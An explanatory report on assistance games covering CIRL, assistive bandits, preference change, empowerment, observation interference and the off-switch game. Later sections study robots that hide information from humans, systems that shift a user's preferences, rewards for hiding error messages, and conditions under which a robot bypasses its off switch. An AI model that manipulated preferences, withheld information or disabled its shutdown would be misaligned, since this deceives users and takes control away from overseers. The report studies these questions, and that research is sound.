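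Nayebi describes the upper and lower bounds as closely matching, but they match only up to polynomial terms, which can be large. For two agents, one objective and ε = δ = 0.1, the last term of the upper bound is 1.28 million. *The Complexity of Agreement* shows that two agents with a common prior need only about 1/(δε²) messages, which is 1,000 for these values. That paper's best lower bound for all methods is only log(1/ε).

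For agents with limited computing power, the upper bounds on the number of computing steps needed are very large. Nayebi considers two agents with a common prior, one objective and ε = δ = 1/2, whose conversation must also be hard to distinguish from one between perfect reasoners. The upper bound in this case is a number with about 19 trillion digits, but it applies to one method, and a better method might need far fewer steps. Nayebi also proves a lower bound that grows exponentially with D, but only for methods in which agents estimate each other's views by sampling, and only when their priors differ on something extremely rare.

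### From agreement back to reward

Nayebi treats CIRL as the case M = 1 and N = 2, with a common prior. This reduces the general lower bound to a term proportional to log(1/ε), which is about ten bits for ε = 1/1000 if we ignore the constant. A human with three actions can convey at most log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits per round, so it follows that she would need at least seven rounds to convey ten bits. If she is the only source of information for ten robots, only ten of the group's 55 pairs include her.

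These figures don't measure how much reward a CIRL team loses, because players can act perfectly without agreeing. When the woman points at the tea, she expects her drink to be worth 8.5, while the robot already knows whether it will be worth 10 or 4. On a scale from 0 to 1, her estimate is 0.85 and the robot's is 1 or 0.4, so they haven't agreed to within 0.1. Yet no joint policy could earn more than theirs. In the lamp example, they agree from the start and still lose 4. Nayebi points out that the agents can agree on which action is best instead of on expected scores. But the woman and the robot already agree that "the lamp is on" has a 50 per cent chance of being the best report, and they still don't know whether to make it.

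Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' definition of CIRL allows policies that use the full history, and the human and robot lose nothing by relying on the current state and the robot's belief instead. This weakens Nayebi's criticism that CIRL's Markovian assumption may stop agents from using richer histories.

The criticism of the common prior is more serious. If twenty yes-or-no facts about a household affect the reward, D is 2²⁰, or about a million. In the worst case, agents that build a common prior in the standard way then have to exchange a number of bits proportional to a million times ν. A CIRL game avoids this exchange by giving both players the same prior before play begins, but someone designing a real robot would first have to find out what the human's prior is.

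## A human who learns the reward from experience

Someone who has never tried tea or coffee can't tell a robot which she prefers, but she can find out by drinking them. Her private information therefore grows during play, unlike the fixed signal of the previous section. The robot has to help her discover what she likes and infer from her behaviour what she has discovered.

*Cooperative Reinforcement Learning*, a senior thesis by Chan (2017), models this situation as a game. A cooperative reinforcement learning (CRL) game has the same components as a CIRL game, but neither player sees θ, and only the human observes the size of each reward. She learns about θ from her rewards, and the robot learns about θ from what she does next. CIRL is the special case in which she learns θ exactly from her first reward.

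### Tea or coffee

In Chan's main example, a woman has one drink a day. She is equally likely to prefer tea or coffee, and doesn't know which she prefers. The drink she prefers gives her a reward of 1 and the other gives her 0. Before she wakes up, the robot can make tea, make coffee, or leave the choice to her. If she makes the drink herself, the effort reduces her reward by 0.1.

If she already knew her preference, the robot should watch what she makes on the first day and make the same drink every day after that. But here her first choice is only a guess, so a robot that copies it earns an average of 0.5 a day. She would do better without the robot, because after a single taste she knows which drink she prefers and can earn 0.9 a day by making it herself.

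Under the best plan, the robot makes either drink on the first day so that she learns her preference. On the second day it lets her choose and make the drink, and from then on it makes the same one. This earns a reward of 1 a day from the third day. The totals in the table are calculated for 15 days, the length of the game in Chan's experiments.

| Robot's plan | Day 1 | Day 2 | Each later day | Total |
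|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy her first choice | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 7.4 |
| Always leave it to her | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 13.0 |
| Make a drink, watch her choose, then copy her | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1 | 14.4 |

Under the first plan, she knows by the end of day one whether she wants the other drink, but the robot never gives her another chance to show it.

The robot can help even when making a drink takes her no effort, if she doesn't explore enough on her own. Suppose she starts out believing that both drinks are worth −1, and always picks the one with the higher estimate. Whichever drink she tries first turns out better than she expected, even if it is worth 0, so she never tries the other. Half the time, she keeps drinking the wrong one. The robot can prevent this by making her one of each before letting her choose.

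### A belief about her belief

In a CIRL game, the robot's belief about θ summarizes everything it needs from the past. This is no longer true in the tea or coffee example. At the start, the robot thinks the human is equally likely to prefer either drink. It still thinks so after she makes herself a drink on day one, because her choice was a guess. But its best action has changed from making her a drink to letting her choose, because she now knows something about her preference that the robot doesn't (a derivation).

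The robot therefore needs beliefs about both θ and what she believes. This is why Chan concludes that the reduction from the original CIRL paper doesn't work for CRL games. A coordinator could still plan for both players, but its hidden state would have to include every reward she has observed. If each reward is 0 or 1, there are 2¹⁵ = 32,768 possible sequences after 15 rounds. Chan therefore treats the game as a general Dec-POMDP. The thesis doesn't show that CRL games are among the hardest Dec-POMDPs, and they may be easier, because only one player has private information.

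Chan's remedy is to limit the human's memory. Let Φ be the set of memory states she can be in. In each round, she uses her memory and her latest reward to choose an action and a new memory state. The game then becomes a POMDP with

|S| · |Θ| · |Φ|

hidden states, however long it lasts. The proof follows the earlier coordinator reduction, except that the human's rule now covers her memory update as well as her action.

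In the tea-or-coffee example, she needs only three memory states: "I don't know yet", "I prefer tea" and "I prefer coffee". With two values of θ, that makes six hidden states. Strictly, the hidden state should also include the latest reward, because her next action depends on it, and this doubles the number to 12 (a derivation).

The human can learn well with a small memory. Suppose there are four drinks whose quality varies from day to day, each independently of the others. She needs to remember only how many good cups of each she has had, not their order. If she has had three of the drinks four times each and the fourth three times, there are 5 × 5 × 5 × 4 = 500 possible sets of counts, compared with 32,768 possible sequences of good and bad cups (again a derivation).

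The coordinator still has to consider 6⁶ = 46,656 rules, because with two actions, three memory states and two possible rewards, a rule must specify one of six outcomes for each of six situations. Chan's second theorem avoids this search by assuming that the robot knows the rule the human follows. The robot then solves a POMDP with only its own actions, of which there are three in this game. Chan also considers this assumption more realistic, since people are unlikely to coordinate perfectly with an optimal robot. However, the robot then depends on a correct model of how the human learns.

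### The assistive bandit, round by round

Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2019), in *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit*, studied a simpler version in more depth. A multi-armed bandit is a standard model of learning by trial and error, named after a row of slot machines. Each machine, or arm, pays out at its own unknown rate, and a player has to balance trying new arms against using the best one so far. In the assistive version, each round goes as follows:

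1. The human suggests an arm, based on the arms pulled so far and the rewards they gave.
2. The robot sees her suggestion and pulls an arm, which may be a different one. Its choice can depend on all her suggestions and all its own pulls, but not on any rewards.
3. The human sees which arm the robot pulled and what it paid.

The team tries to minimize regret, the difference between the average reward of the best arm and that of the chosen arms. If the best lunch is worth 0.8 and the robot orders one worth 0.5, the regret for that day is 0.3. A team is consistent if its average regret per round falls towards 0. Its total regret may still grow, but more and more slowly.

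The robot can never know more about the arms than a player who saw all the rewards, so the assistive bandit is at least as hard as the ordinary one. For any strategy in an ordinary bandit, there are payout rates that make total regret grow at least as fast as the logarithm of the number of rounds.

### Assisting someone who knows, and someone who is learning

Helping a human who already knows the best arm is much easier, even if she makes mistakes. Suppose her suggestions are independent from round to round and the best arm is the one she suggests most often. The robot simply pulls the arm she has suggested most so far. Let f* be the probability that she suggests the best arm, fᵢ the probability that she suggests arm i, and μ* and μᵢ the average rewards of the two arms. Chan and colleagues prove that the total regret is at most

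Σᵢ (μ* − μᵢ) / (√f* − √fᵢ)²,

adding over the worse arms.

The proof uses a Chernoff bound, a standard limit on how likely a count is to stray far from its average. After t rounds, the probability that a worse arm i leads the count is at most e^(−t(√f* − √fᵢ)²). These probabilities shrink fast enough that their sum over infinitely many rounds is finite. For example, if two arms differ by 0.2 in value and she suggests the better one 80 per cent of the time, then (√f* − √fᵢ)² is 0.2 and the total regret is at most 1 on average (a derivation).

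The same robot can fail badly while the human is still learning the reward. Suppose her usual lunch is always worth 0.5, and a new dish is worth 1 with probability 4/5 and 0 otherwise, for an average of 0.8. She always suggests the dish with the higher average so far, starting with the new one. With probability 1/5, the new dish is worth 0 the first time she has it, so she suggests her usual lunch next. Each dish then has one suggestion. If the robot breaks the tie in favour of her latest suggestion, it orders the usual lunch. She learns nothing more about the new dish, so they stick with the usual one for ever, at an average loss of 0.3 a day (a derivation).

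Chan and colleagues prove that a greedy learner and a most-frequent-arm robot are inconsistent in some bandits, using a similar example with one known and one unknown arm. With positive probability, both players choose the known arm in the same round, and after that they never leave it. Random mistakes by a human who knows what she wants tend to average out, but a learner's early mistake can keep her from getting the evidence that would correct it.

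The robot can fix this by exploring on a schedule. It might try each dish in turn in rounds 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, and otherwise order what she has suggested most often. It would explore 10 times in the first 100 rounds and 100 times in the first 10,000, so exploration takes up a shrinking share of the rounds. But every dish still comes up infinitely often, so her averages approach the true values. If she suggests the dish with the highest average more often than any other, her most frequent suggestion eventually becomes the best dish. The team is therefore consistent, although the robot never sees a reward and she might never have tried the best dish by herself.

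### Why a worse learner can be a better partner

Win-stay-lose-shift is a simple strategy for a bandit whose arms pay either 1 or 0. If the last arm paid, the human suggests it again. Otherwise she suggests one of the others at random. She remembers only one round, so she never settles on the best arm. With two arms that pay 80 and 40 per cent of the time, she would suggest the worse one a quarter of the time in the long run, at an average loss of 0.1 per round (derived here).

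Yet Chan and colleagues prove that a robot can help the human reach the lowest regret possible in an ordinary bandit. In their proof, the human suggests the arm the robot just pulled if it gave a reward of 1, and a different arm if it gave 0. The robot can therefore infer the reward from each pull and follow the best strategy available to someone who sees the rewards.

A human who learns better may reveal less to the robot about her rewards. Someone who has enjoyed 30 good cups of tea won't switch to coffee after one bad cup, so the robot can't infer from her next suggestion that the cup was bad. A win-stay-lose-shift human repeats her choice after a good cup and switches after a bad one, so the robot can infer how each cup was and keep the long record that she doesn't.

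Chan and colleagues also give a general limit on how well a team can do. Mutual information measures, in bits, how much one quantity reveals about another. If the robot pulls a wrong arm in round t with probability at most f, her suggestions up to then must contain at least

(1 − f) · log₂N − 1

bits of information about which of the N arms is best. This follows from Fano's inequality, which relates the chance of guessing something wrongly to how much information the guesser has. The bound assumes that every arm is equally likely to be the best beforehand. With four arms and a 10 per cent chance of error, it requires only 0.8 bits, but with 1,024 arms it requires 8.

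The human's suggestions must contain at least as much information about the rewards she has observed as about the arms, because those rewards are her only evidence about the arms. Even frequent suggestions are therefore no use until she has tried enough of the arms, and the robot controls which ones she tries.

### What happened in simulation

Chan and colleagues tested these ideas in a game with four arms and 50 rounds. Each arm paid 1 with some probability, drawn evenly from 0 to 1. The best of four such arms pays 80 per cent of the time on average, so a team that knew it from the start would earn 40 (a derivation). The simulated humans followed one of five learning rules:

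- **ε-greedy:** choose the arm with the best average so far, but a random one 10 per cent of the time
- **Win-stay-lose-shift:** as above
- **Thompson sampling:** choose each arm with the probability that it is the best, given the rewards so far
- **Upper credible limit:** favour arms that look good or that she has rarely tried, with some randomness
- **Gittins index:** follow the optimal strategy for an endless bandit in which later rewards count for less

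The researchers trained a neural network to assist each kind of learner. Training used the simulated rewards, but the network saw only the suggestions and its own past pulls. The network's help significantly improved the results of every learner except the one using the Gittins index, which was already close to optimal. With help, the win-stay-lose-shift learner had an average regret of 3.5, compared with 3.2 for the best learner without help. The remaining gap came from imperfect training.

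When a robot helped, learning rules whose first five suggestions revealed more about the best arm had lower regret (correlation −0.82). Rules with less randomness were generally easier to assist.

In another version, the robot either pulls an arm itself or lets the human pull one, as in the tea or coffee example. The trained robots first tried the arms for her, then watched her choose, and then used what they had learned. Robots trained with a human who already knew the best arm skipped the first stage. Win-stay-lose-shift was less helpful in this version because every choice she uses as a signal also determines the team's reward.

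Chan had found similar behaviour in the earlier thesis. The trained robot made one drink for a good learner and one of each drink for the learner who didn't explore. For someone who picked her favourite only 80 per cent of the time, the robot watched at least two choices before taking over.

### When the robot is wrong about how she learns

A win-stay-lose-shift human can be an ideal partner only if the robot knows her rule. Suppose two dishes please her 80 and 60 per cent of the time, and the robot treats her suggestions as votes for the dish she thinks is better. If the robot starts with the worse dish, she suggests it again 60 per cent of the time, so the worse dish can stay ahead in the count for ever. A robot that knew her rule would treat the 60 per cent as the dish's success rate and try the other dish for comparison (a derivation).

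To measure how much such mistakes hurt performance, Chan and colleagues paired every trained robot with every kind of human. The table shows how much the robot's help changed the total reward over 50 rounds.

| How she learns | Robot has the right model | Robot expects another kind of learner | Robot assumes she already knows |
|---|---|---|---|
| ε-greedy | +2.13 | −2.20 to −0.11 | −3.95 |
| Win-stay-lose-shift | +3.75 | −2.21 to +0.94 | −1.97 |
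| Thompson sampling | +0.60 | −1.53 to +0.66 | −0.19 |
| Upper credible limit | +2.43 | −1.19 to +2.51 | +1.28 |
| Gittins index | −0.71 | −1.09 to −0.28 | −1.50 |

The win-stay-lose-shift human gained the most from a robot that knew her learning rule, but lost at least three quarters of this gain with every other robot. A worse learner can therefore be a better partner when the robot knows her rule, but there is little reason to expect this when the robot has to guess it.

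When the robot assumed that the human already knew what she wanted, its help was worse than none for every learner except one. In a separate test, a program inferred the payout rates from her first five choices. When it wrongly assumed that she already knew the best arm, its estimates for three of the five learners were worse than if it had never watched her.

Some wrong models did much less damage. A robot trained for the ε-greedy learner helped all four of the learners who had room to improve. A learner following the upper credible limit rule, which researchers have used to model how people play bandits, also did better with four of the five wrong models than without help. This is encouraging for robots that serve real people, but the experiments used only simulated people. The bandit also has no state that changes over time, so a choice made today can't change the options available tomorrow.

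Most recent theory, including Lazarski and Fisac's, assumes that the human knows what she wants. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues also let the assistant see the rewards, so its task is almost the reverse of that in Chan's games, where only the human sees the rewards and has to learn from them.

### Learning a preference or acquiring one

In Chan's games, θ never changes. The woman preferred coffee all along and needed to taste it to find out. But people's preferences can also change, sometimes because of what a robot does. Suppose she asks for tea, the robot serves coffee for a week, and then she asks for coffee. She may have discovered that she already preferred coffee, or the week of coffee may have changed her preference. Her choices are the same in both cases, so the robot can't tell from them alone which happened (a derivation).

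*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models the second possibility. In its dynamic reward Markov decision process, each action can change the person's cognitive state as well as the state of the world. The cognitive state includes her preferences, beliefs and emotions, and determines how she evaluates what happens.

In one example, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories. He hates the first exposure, which is worth −100 to him, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, for whom each further exposure is worth +100. If the system counts each reward as Bob feels it at the time, three exposures total +100, so it should convert him, even though the original Bob would never have wanted it to.

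Counting only the original person's preferences can fail as well. Derek wants above all to be a poet, but would hate being one. A system that serves his original wish encourages him to become a poet and then keeps him one even though he is unhappy. If Bob were already a conspiracy theorist when such a system learned his preferences, it would try to keep him one even if he later changed his mind. Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible objectives and find that each either encourages influence that people may not want or is so cautious that the system can hardly do anything.

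Planning less far ahead doesn't reliably help. It can remove the incentive for slow manipulation, but it can also leave the later harms of influence out of the plan, such as readers losing trust after they click on clickbait.

Carroll and colleagues say that a policy influences someone if it changes how her cognitive state is likely to develop, compared with a system that does nothing. Cognitive state includes beliefs, so making a woman her first cup of tea also counts as influence. A rule against all influence would therefore forbid the robot from letting her explore.

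One of their proposals separates the two cases better. They call a policy unambiguously desirable if every version of the person that could arise likes it at least as much as inaction. In the tea or coffee case, the best plan for 15 days passes this test. If the robot makes tea on day one and she turns out to prefer coffee, the total is 13.9. Alone, she would earn at most 13.5, even if she guessed correctly on the first day. If she turns out to prefer tea, the total with the robot is 14.9. Before she has tasted anything, she expects 14.4 with the robot and 13 without it (a derivation). In Bob's case, only inaction passes, because his two possible selves disagree about the conspiracy theories.

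The test requires a list of the people she might become and what each would want, which a real robot wouldn't have. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues avoid the problem by fixing the whole sequence of preferences before play begins, so the assistant can't change it. They also prove fundamental limits on learning to assist well when preferences can adapt during play.

### Helping without inferring the reward

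If the human doesn't know her reward and might acquire a new one, a robot could try to help without working out what it is. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) proposes that the robot should maximize her empowerment, meaning how much her actions affect what happens later. The measure is the mutual information between her current action aᴴ and a later state s⁺, added up over time with discounting:

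E = Σₜ γᵗ · I(aᴴₜ ; s⁺ | sₜ)

Suppose the human stands before two doors and is equally likely to try either. If both are locked, her choice has no effect and her empowerment is 0 bits. If the robot unlocks both, her choice determines which room she ends up in, so her empowerment is 1 bit. The robot can increase her empowerment this way without knowing which room she prefers.

The method trains neural networks to estimate how much the human's action improves predictions of later states, and rewards the robot for increasing this. In tests, the robot played Overcooked, a game in which two players prepare dishes together, with a simulated human that imitated recorded players. In a cramped kitchen, the pair scored 91.3 with this method, compared with 39.2 when the robot inferred the human's reward and 69.3 when it acted at random. The method also scored highest in two other kitchens, but by smaller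 margins. In one case, the robot waited to see which pot the human put an onion in and then added another to the same pot, although a different pot was nearly full.

The paper also proves a link between empowerment and reward. If the robot plans far enough ahead,

√E ≤ (β/e) · J,

where J is the human's average reward, e is about 2.718, and β measures how reliably she chooses better actions. More empowerment therefore guarantees her a higher minimum reward. The theorem needs three assumptions:

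- She is Boltzmann-rational, so she usually picks actions that are good for her true reward.
- J is an average over many possible rewards, spread evenly over the states of the world.
- With enough time, she can reach every state.

The first assumption rules out the human in this section, because she can't favour actions that are good for her true reward until she has learned what it is. The second assumption means the guarantee holds on average across many possible people but may fail for any particular one.

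In the tea-or-coffee example, maximizing her empowerment protects her freedom to explore but doesn't ensure that she explores. While she is still guessing, leaving the choice to her gives her 1 bit of empowerment over what she drinks, and making the drink for her gives her none. A robot that maximized her empowerment over each day's drink would therefore leave the first day to her and give up the free taste. It would also have no reason to introduce the other drink to someone who always makes the same one. Because the measure depends on what she actually does, someone who never varies her choice has no empowerment over her drink, whatever the robot does (a derivation).

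Keeping her options open can also conflict with what she wants. The paper gives the example of a family that decides to have a child and so has fewer choices of holiday. The robot also has to observe her actions. The experiments included no real people.

Assistance can also harm people other than the user. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) placed a bystander in a simulated grid with a user and an assistant that maximized the user's empowerment. Depending on the setup, the assistant reduced the bystander's empowerment in 27 to 96 per cent of randomly generated grids, for example by pushing a box out of the user's way and into the bystander's. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) criticizes earlier work on empowerment for ignoring people's limited rationality, whether they reach their goals, and how to combine the interests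 of several people. Its objective takes these into account but relies on a given model of how people behave. For a human who is still learning her reward, the robot would need to know something about how she learns, as in the assistive bandit.

### Assistants for people still forming preferences

Researchers have recently begun to study this problem in conversation, where an assistant can show examples and explain features as well as watch what people choose. Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin (2026), in *Beyond expert users*, modelled a shopper who at first has preferences about only some of a product's features. A question is enough to bring out a preference about price. For other features, such as neckline shape, she may need to see examples. For technical ones, such as the difference between two fabrics, she may need an explanation.

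The researchers asked 25 people about ten features of a sweater. None could state a preference about every feature when first asked. Participants formed a preference 85 per cent of the time after seeing examples they had requested, and 75 per cent of the time after an explanation. Different people needed help with different features, so an assistant can't rely on one fixed list.

They then tested five language models with simulated shoppers. Each model could talk with the shopper for up to five turns and then recommend five items, from which she picked one. Claude Sonnet 4.6 found the right item 94.3 per cent of the time when it received all her preferences at the start, but the pair succeeded only 27.6 per cent of the time when she had to form them in conversation. No model succeeded more than 56 per cent of the time for any type of product. The models asked many questions and showed examples,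 but didn't volunteer technical explanations. GPT-5.2 succeeded 57.0 per cent of the time when questions alone could bring out every preference, and 27.7 per cent when some required examples or explanations.

Replacing one model's descriptions of its examples with complete ones raised its success rate from 36 to 46 per cent, so part of the failure was easy to reduce. The simulated shoppers may have been easier to help than real ones, because they formed each preference after one suitable message and never forgot or revised it.

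Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *DiscoverLLM*, trained models to better help users discover what they want. Their simulated user starts with a vague wish, such as for a poem about an animal, and has more specific wishes that she can't yet express. If the assistant writes about a dog, she may realize that she wants the poem to be about a pet, and later that she wants it to be about a cat. Training rewards the assistant for each wish she discovers and penalizes long replies. Across writing and drawing tasks, the trained models helped simulated users discover about 10 per cent more than the best alternatives did, in conversations about a third shorter. In a study with 75 people, participants were also more satisfied and worked faster with the trained models.

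Both models of the user keep the main assumption of Chan's games, that the right answer exists before the conversation starts. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that real people may form their wishes during the conversation, which would give the assistant more influence over what they end up wanting. In their simulator, the assistant can earn a reward only for revealing a wish the user already had. A system trained the same way on real conversations could earn one for creating a new wish, unless its designers could tell the two apart (a derivation).

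### What several robots would add

No published result appears to cover several robots that serve a human who is still learning her reward. Chan's two games and the conversational studies have only one robot, and the SCHooL project's game has many robots but fully informed humans. The results below are therefore derived in this report.

Pooled robots still count as one robot, so Chan's theorem about limited memory applies to them and there are still |S|·|Θ|·|Φ| hidden states.

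The main benefit of having several robots would be faster sampling. Suppose a woman wants to find her favourite among 12 dishes, one taste of each is enough, and each robot can cook one dish per evening. One robot needs 12 evenings, three robots need four, and 12 robots need one. She then has to tell them which dish she liked best. If she can send one of three signals each evening, this takes three more evenings, because two evenings allow only nine messages. Going from one robot to 12 therefore reduces the total from 15 evenings to four, and adding more robots doesn't reduce it further.

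This works only if she can judge each dish separately. In a CRL game, she observes only the total reward. If one robot changes the dinner and another changes the music, and each change is worth either 0 or 1, she can't tell from a total of 1 which change she liked. The robots would do better to try their changes on different evenings, which removes the advantage of having a second one.

Win-stay-lose-shift also cannot reveal every reward when there are several robots. With one robot, the human's suggestion to stay or switch reveals a single reward of 0 or 1. Two robots produce four possible pairs of rewards, so she would need a signal with at least four values to report both.

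If the robots don't share what they see, they may also disagree about how much she has learned. Suppose her home robot gives a probability of 1/2 that a robot at her office served her coffee, which would have taught her whether she prefers it to tea. When she makes tea at home the next morning, her choice is certain to be right if she has tasted coffee and has an even chance of being right if she hasn't. The home robot should therefore be only 75 per cent sure that she prefers tea. If the office robot told it that she had been served coffee, it would be certain, even without being told whether she enjoyed it.

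## A robot that sees what the human cannot

A person can know exactly what she wants without knowing which action will achieve it. Someone installing a program knows how much a working copy is worth to her, but not whether the version she picked will run on her computer. She knows the reward parameter θ but can't see the whole state. A robot that sees the part she can't may have reason to control what she sees, or to act without asking her.

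Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025), in *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, extended CIRL to this case. A partially observable assistance game (POAG) has all the ingredients of a CIRL game and two more:

- Ωᴴ and Ωᴿ, the observations that the human and the robot can receive
- O(oᴴ, oᴿ | s′, aᴴ, aᴿ), the probability of each pair of observations, given the new state and both actions

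In the earlier tea and coffee example, each player received one private signal at the start. In a POAG, new signals can arrive at every step, and each player's actions can change what the other sees. A POAG is a Dec-POMDP with two players, so planning for it is NEXP-hard in general.

### What counts as interference

Suppose one thermometer shows the exact temperature and another shows only whether it is freezing. The first is more informative because anyone who reads it can work out what the second shows, while the second doesn't reveal the exact temperature. In general, one signal is at least as informative as another if some function, which may be random but can't depend on the state, turns the first signal into the second in every state.

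Emmons and colleagues call a robot's action observation-interfering if the robot has another action that affects the state and the reward in the same way but gives the human a more informative signal, whatever action she takes. A robot that blocks the human's view while carrying out the rubbish isn't interfering if it has no other way to get the rubbish out.

Interference in this sense makes the human less certain but does not deceive her, as long as she knows the robot's policy or at least has accurate prior probabilities for the possible policies. She can then use Bayes' rule to take the policy into account, and her beliefs stay calibrated, meaning that the things she considers 70 per cent likely are true 70 per cent of the time. A real user may neither know the policy nor have accurate priors.

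### Hiding the options that won't work

In one of the paper's examples, a woman asks her computer, which is the robot here, for a list of versions of CUDA, software that lets programs use graphics chips. The list shows her which of the ten versions are available, but only the robot knows which are compatible with her other software. The robot can remove versions from the list before she sees it. She then picks one and earns a reward of 1 if it is both available and compatible.

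The robot should remove every incompatible version. The woman can then pick anything on the list and earn 1. If every combination with at least one usable version is equally likely, picking from the complete list would earn her only about 0.53 on average (a derivation). Each removal is an observation-interfering action, since the complete list gives her more information about which versions are available. Emmons and colleagues prove that every optimal pair of policies in this game requires such actions. The woman can read the shortened list as if the robot had not changed it, so she doesn't have to decode anything.

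Removing versions from a list can inform a person who knows why the robot removed them. If she knows that the robot removes exactly the incompatible versions, the short list shows her which versions are both available and compatible, which she couldn't have worked out from the complete list. The removals can therefore help her without contradicting the standard result in decision theory that a single decision-maker never does worse by having more information.

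Emmons and colleagues therefore also define interference for whole policies. A policy interferes if, at some step, the robot could have followed another rule that affects the state and reward in the same way but would give a human who knows the rule more information about the state. By this definition, removing the incompatible versions is not interference. Every POAG has an optimal policy pair in which the robot's policy doesn't interfere.

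The proof starts with an optimal pair in which the robot's policy does interfere, and replaces that policy with a more informative one. The human can apply the function that turns the better signal into the worse one and then act as before, so the pair earns the same reward. There might be a still more informative policy, and another after that, so the proof uses the optimal policy that leaves the human least uncertain about the state.

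The same argument gives two conditions under which the robot doesn't need interfering actions. One is that the robot has no private information. For example, suppose a robot installs software on a remote machine, and the installation works half the time. Running an experiment afterwards is worth 1 if the installation worked and −2 if it didn't. The robot can turn on a log that shows the result. Without the log, the human shouldn't run the experiment, so she earns 0. With it, she runs the experiment only after a success and earns 0.5 on average. An optimal robot therefore reveals its failures, although earlier research had found that training on human feedback can reward a system for hiding error messages.

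The other condition is a channel through which the robot can tell the human everything it observes. The robot can then show her the complete list and say which versions are compatible. Emmons and colleagues doubt that this removes the problem in practice, because people need time and effort to read messages and don't always understand them.

### Changing the question to learn what she wants

The robot may also interfere because the human knows something it doesn't. Suppose a woman chooses between two computers for a job. She cares a great deal whether a computer is built around graphics chips or ordinary processors, and a little about which company made the processors. Today both computers have ordinary processors, from different companies. Later, the robot will have to choose for her between a computer with graphics chips and one with ordinary processors.

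If she picks whichever computer gives her more reward today, her choice reveals only which company she prefers. The robot can instead make one of the two look like a graphics machine. Her choice then reveals the preference that matters later, although she may get the wrong company's processor today.

In the formal version, choosing the right company is worth 1 today and choosing the right type of machine is worth 10 later. If all preferences are equally likely, the pair averages 1 + 5 = 6 when the robot shows her the true choice and 0.5 + 10 = 10.5 when it shows her the false one (a derivation). This is interference even when judged over the whole policy, although the robot has no private information.

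A human who played optimally could make the interference unnecessary by picking the left-hand computer if she prefers graphics machines and the right-hand one if she doesn't, ignoring the processors. This also earns 10.5, but the robot has to know the code, and Emmons and colleagues consider such a code implausible without prior agreement. A two-way channel is a simpler remedy. They prove that when both players can share everything they know, some optimal pair of policies needs no interference of either kind, and the human can still choose by immediate reward. A channel from the robot to the human wouldn't be enough, because the robot is the one lacking information here.

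### Making a choice easier

A human who makes mistakes can sometimes do better with less information. In the third case, a woman chooses between two options for a computer command. One is worth 0 and the other is worth either 1 or 7, with equal probability. The robot can show her the full manual, so she learns which option is better and by how much, or a summary, so she learns only which is better.

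She is Boltzmann-rational with β = 1, so she makes more mistakes when the options are closer in value. With the manual, she errs about 27 per cent of the time when the options differ by 1 and about 0.1 per cent when they differ by 7. With the summary, the better option has an expected value of 4, and she errs about 1.8 per cent of the time. She earns 3.86 on average with the manual and 3.93 with the summary, so the robot should withhold the manual.

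Neither player has private information in this game, so the robot isn't sending a message or asking a question. A communication channel wouldn't help, because the human would make the same mistakes with the extra facts however she learned them (a derivation). Emmons and colleagues prove that for every positive β there is a game in which the best robot interferes for this reason, under either definition of interference.

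The result depends heavily on how she makes mistakes. If β is 0.1, she earns 2.60 with the manual and 2.39 with the summary (again a derivation), because she often picks the wrong option even when it is worth 7 less. Emmons and colleagues show that when β is small enough, withholding information never improves the average outcome of a single decision. A robot that misjudged how error-prone she was could therefore hide the manual when she would do better with it.

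### How much to hide

To measure these trade-offs, Emmons and colleagues simulated a choice among five products. Each product's value is the sum of two numbers drawn uniformly at random from 0 to 1. The human sees the first number for every product, and the robot sees the second number for some of them. The robot hides between zero and four products, and the human then chooses among the rest using only the numbers she sees. The researchers varied β from 0.01 to 100 and ran 30,000 trials for each setting.

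The best products to hide are those with the lowest second number, counting any number the robot can't see as 0.5. When the human chose almost at random, the robot did best by hiding four products, which in effect made the choice for her. The more carefully she chose, the more harm it did to hide too many products, because doing so wasted what she knew. The robot had more reason to hide products the more private information it had, and no reason if it had none.

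The table gives average rewards for the two extremes, a human who chooses at random and one who always picks the visible product with the highest first number. The figures follow from the rules of the game and match the pattern in the simulations.

| Products hidden | Random human, robot knows 2 numbers | Careful human, robot knows 0 | Careful human, robot knows 2 | Careful human, robot knows 5 |
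|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.33 | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| 1 | 1.05 | 1.30 | 1.35 | 1.38 |
| 2 | 1.08 | 1.25 | 1.33 | 1.42 |
| 3 | 1.13 | 1.17 | 1.29 | 1.42 |
| 4 | 1.21 | 1.00 | 1.21 | 1.33 |

With a careful human, the gain from hiding is only 0.02 when the robot knows two of the numbers and 0.08 when it knows all five. The simulated human never infers anything from a product's absence, and the study included no real people.

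### The off-switch game

A robot with private information can go further than hiding things and take the decision itself. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, studied when a robot would let a human switch it off. The robot is considering an action worth U to her. She knows U, but the robot has only a belief about it. The robot moves first and has three choices:

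- act at once, bypassing the off switch, for a reward of U
- switch itself off, for a reward of 0
- propose the action and wait, so that she can allow it (U) or switch the robot off (0)

If she is rational, she allows the action when U is positive and switches the robot off when U is negative. Waiting is therefore worth the average of max(U, 0). Since max(U, 0) is never less than U or 0, waiting is never worse than the alternatives. It is strictly better whenever the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative.

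For example, suppose the robot believes that an action is worth 10 with probability 0.9 and −20 with probability 0.1. Acting at once is worth 9 − 2 = 7 on average. Waiting is worth 9 on average, because the human will stop the action in the bad case. The robot therefore gains 2 by not disabling its off switch, even though it is 90 per cent sure the action is good.

This incentive weakens if she makes mistakes. If she gives the wrong answer with probability e in either case, waiting is worth 9 − 11e, and the robot should act at once when e is above 2/11, or about 18 per cent (a derivation). Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch. When the robot's belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², they show that the gain from waiting is

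Δ = σ² · E[π′(U)] − |μ| · Pr(C).

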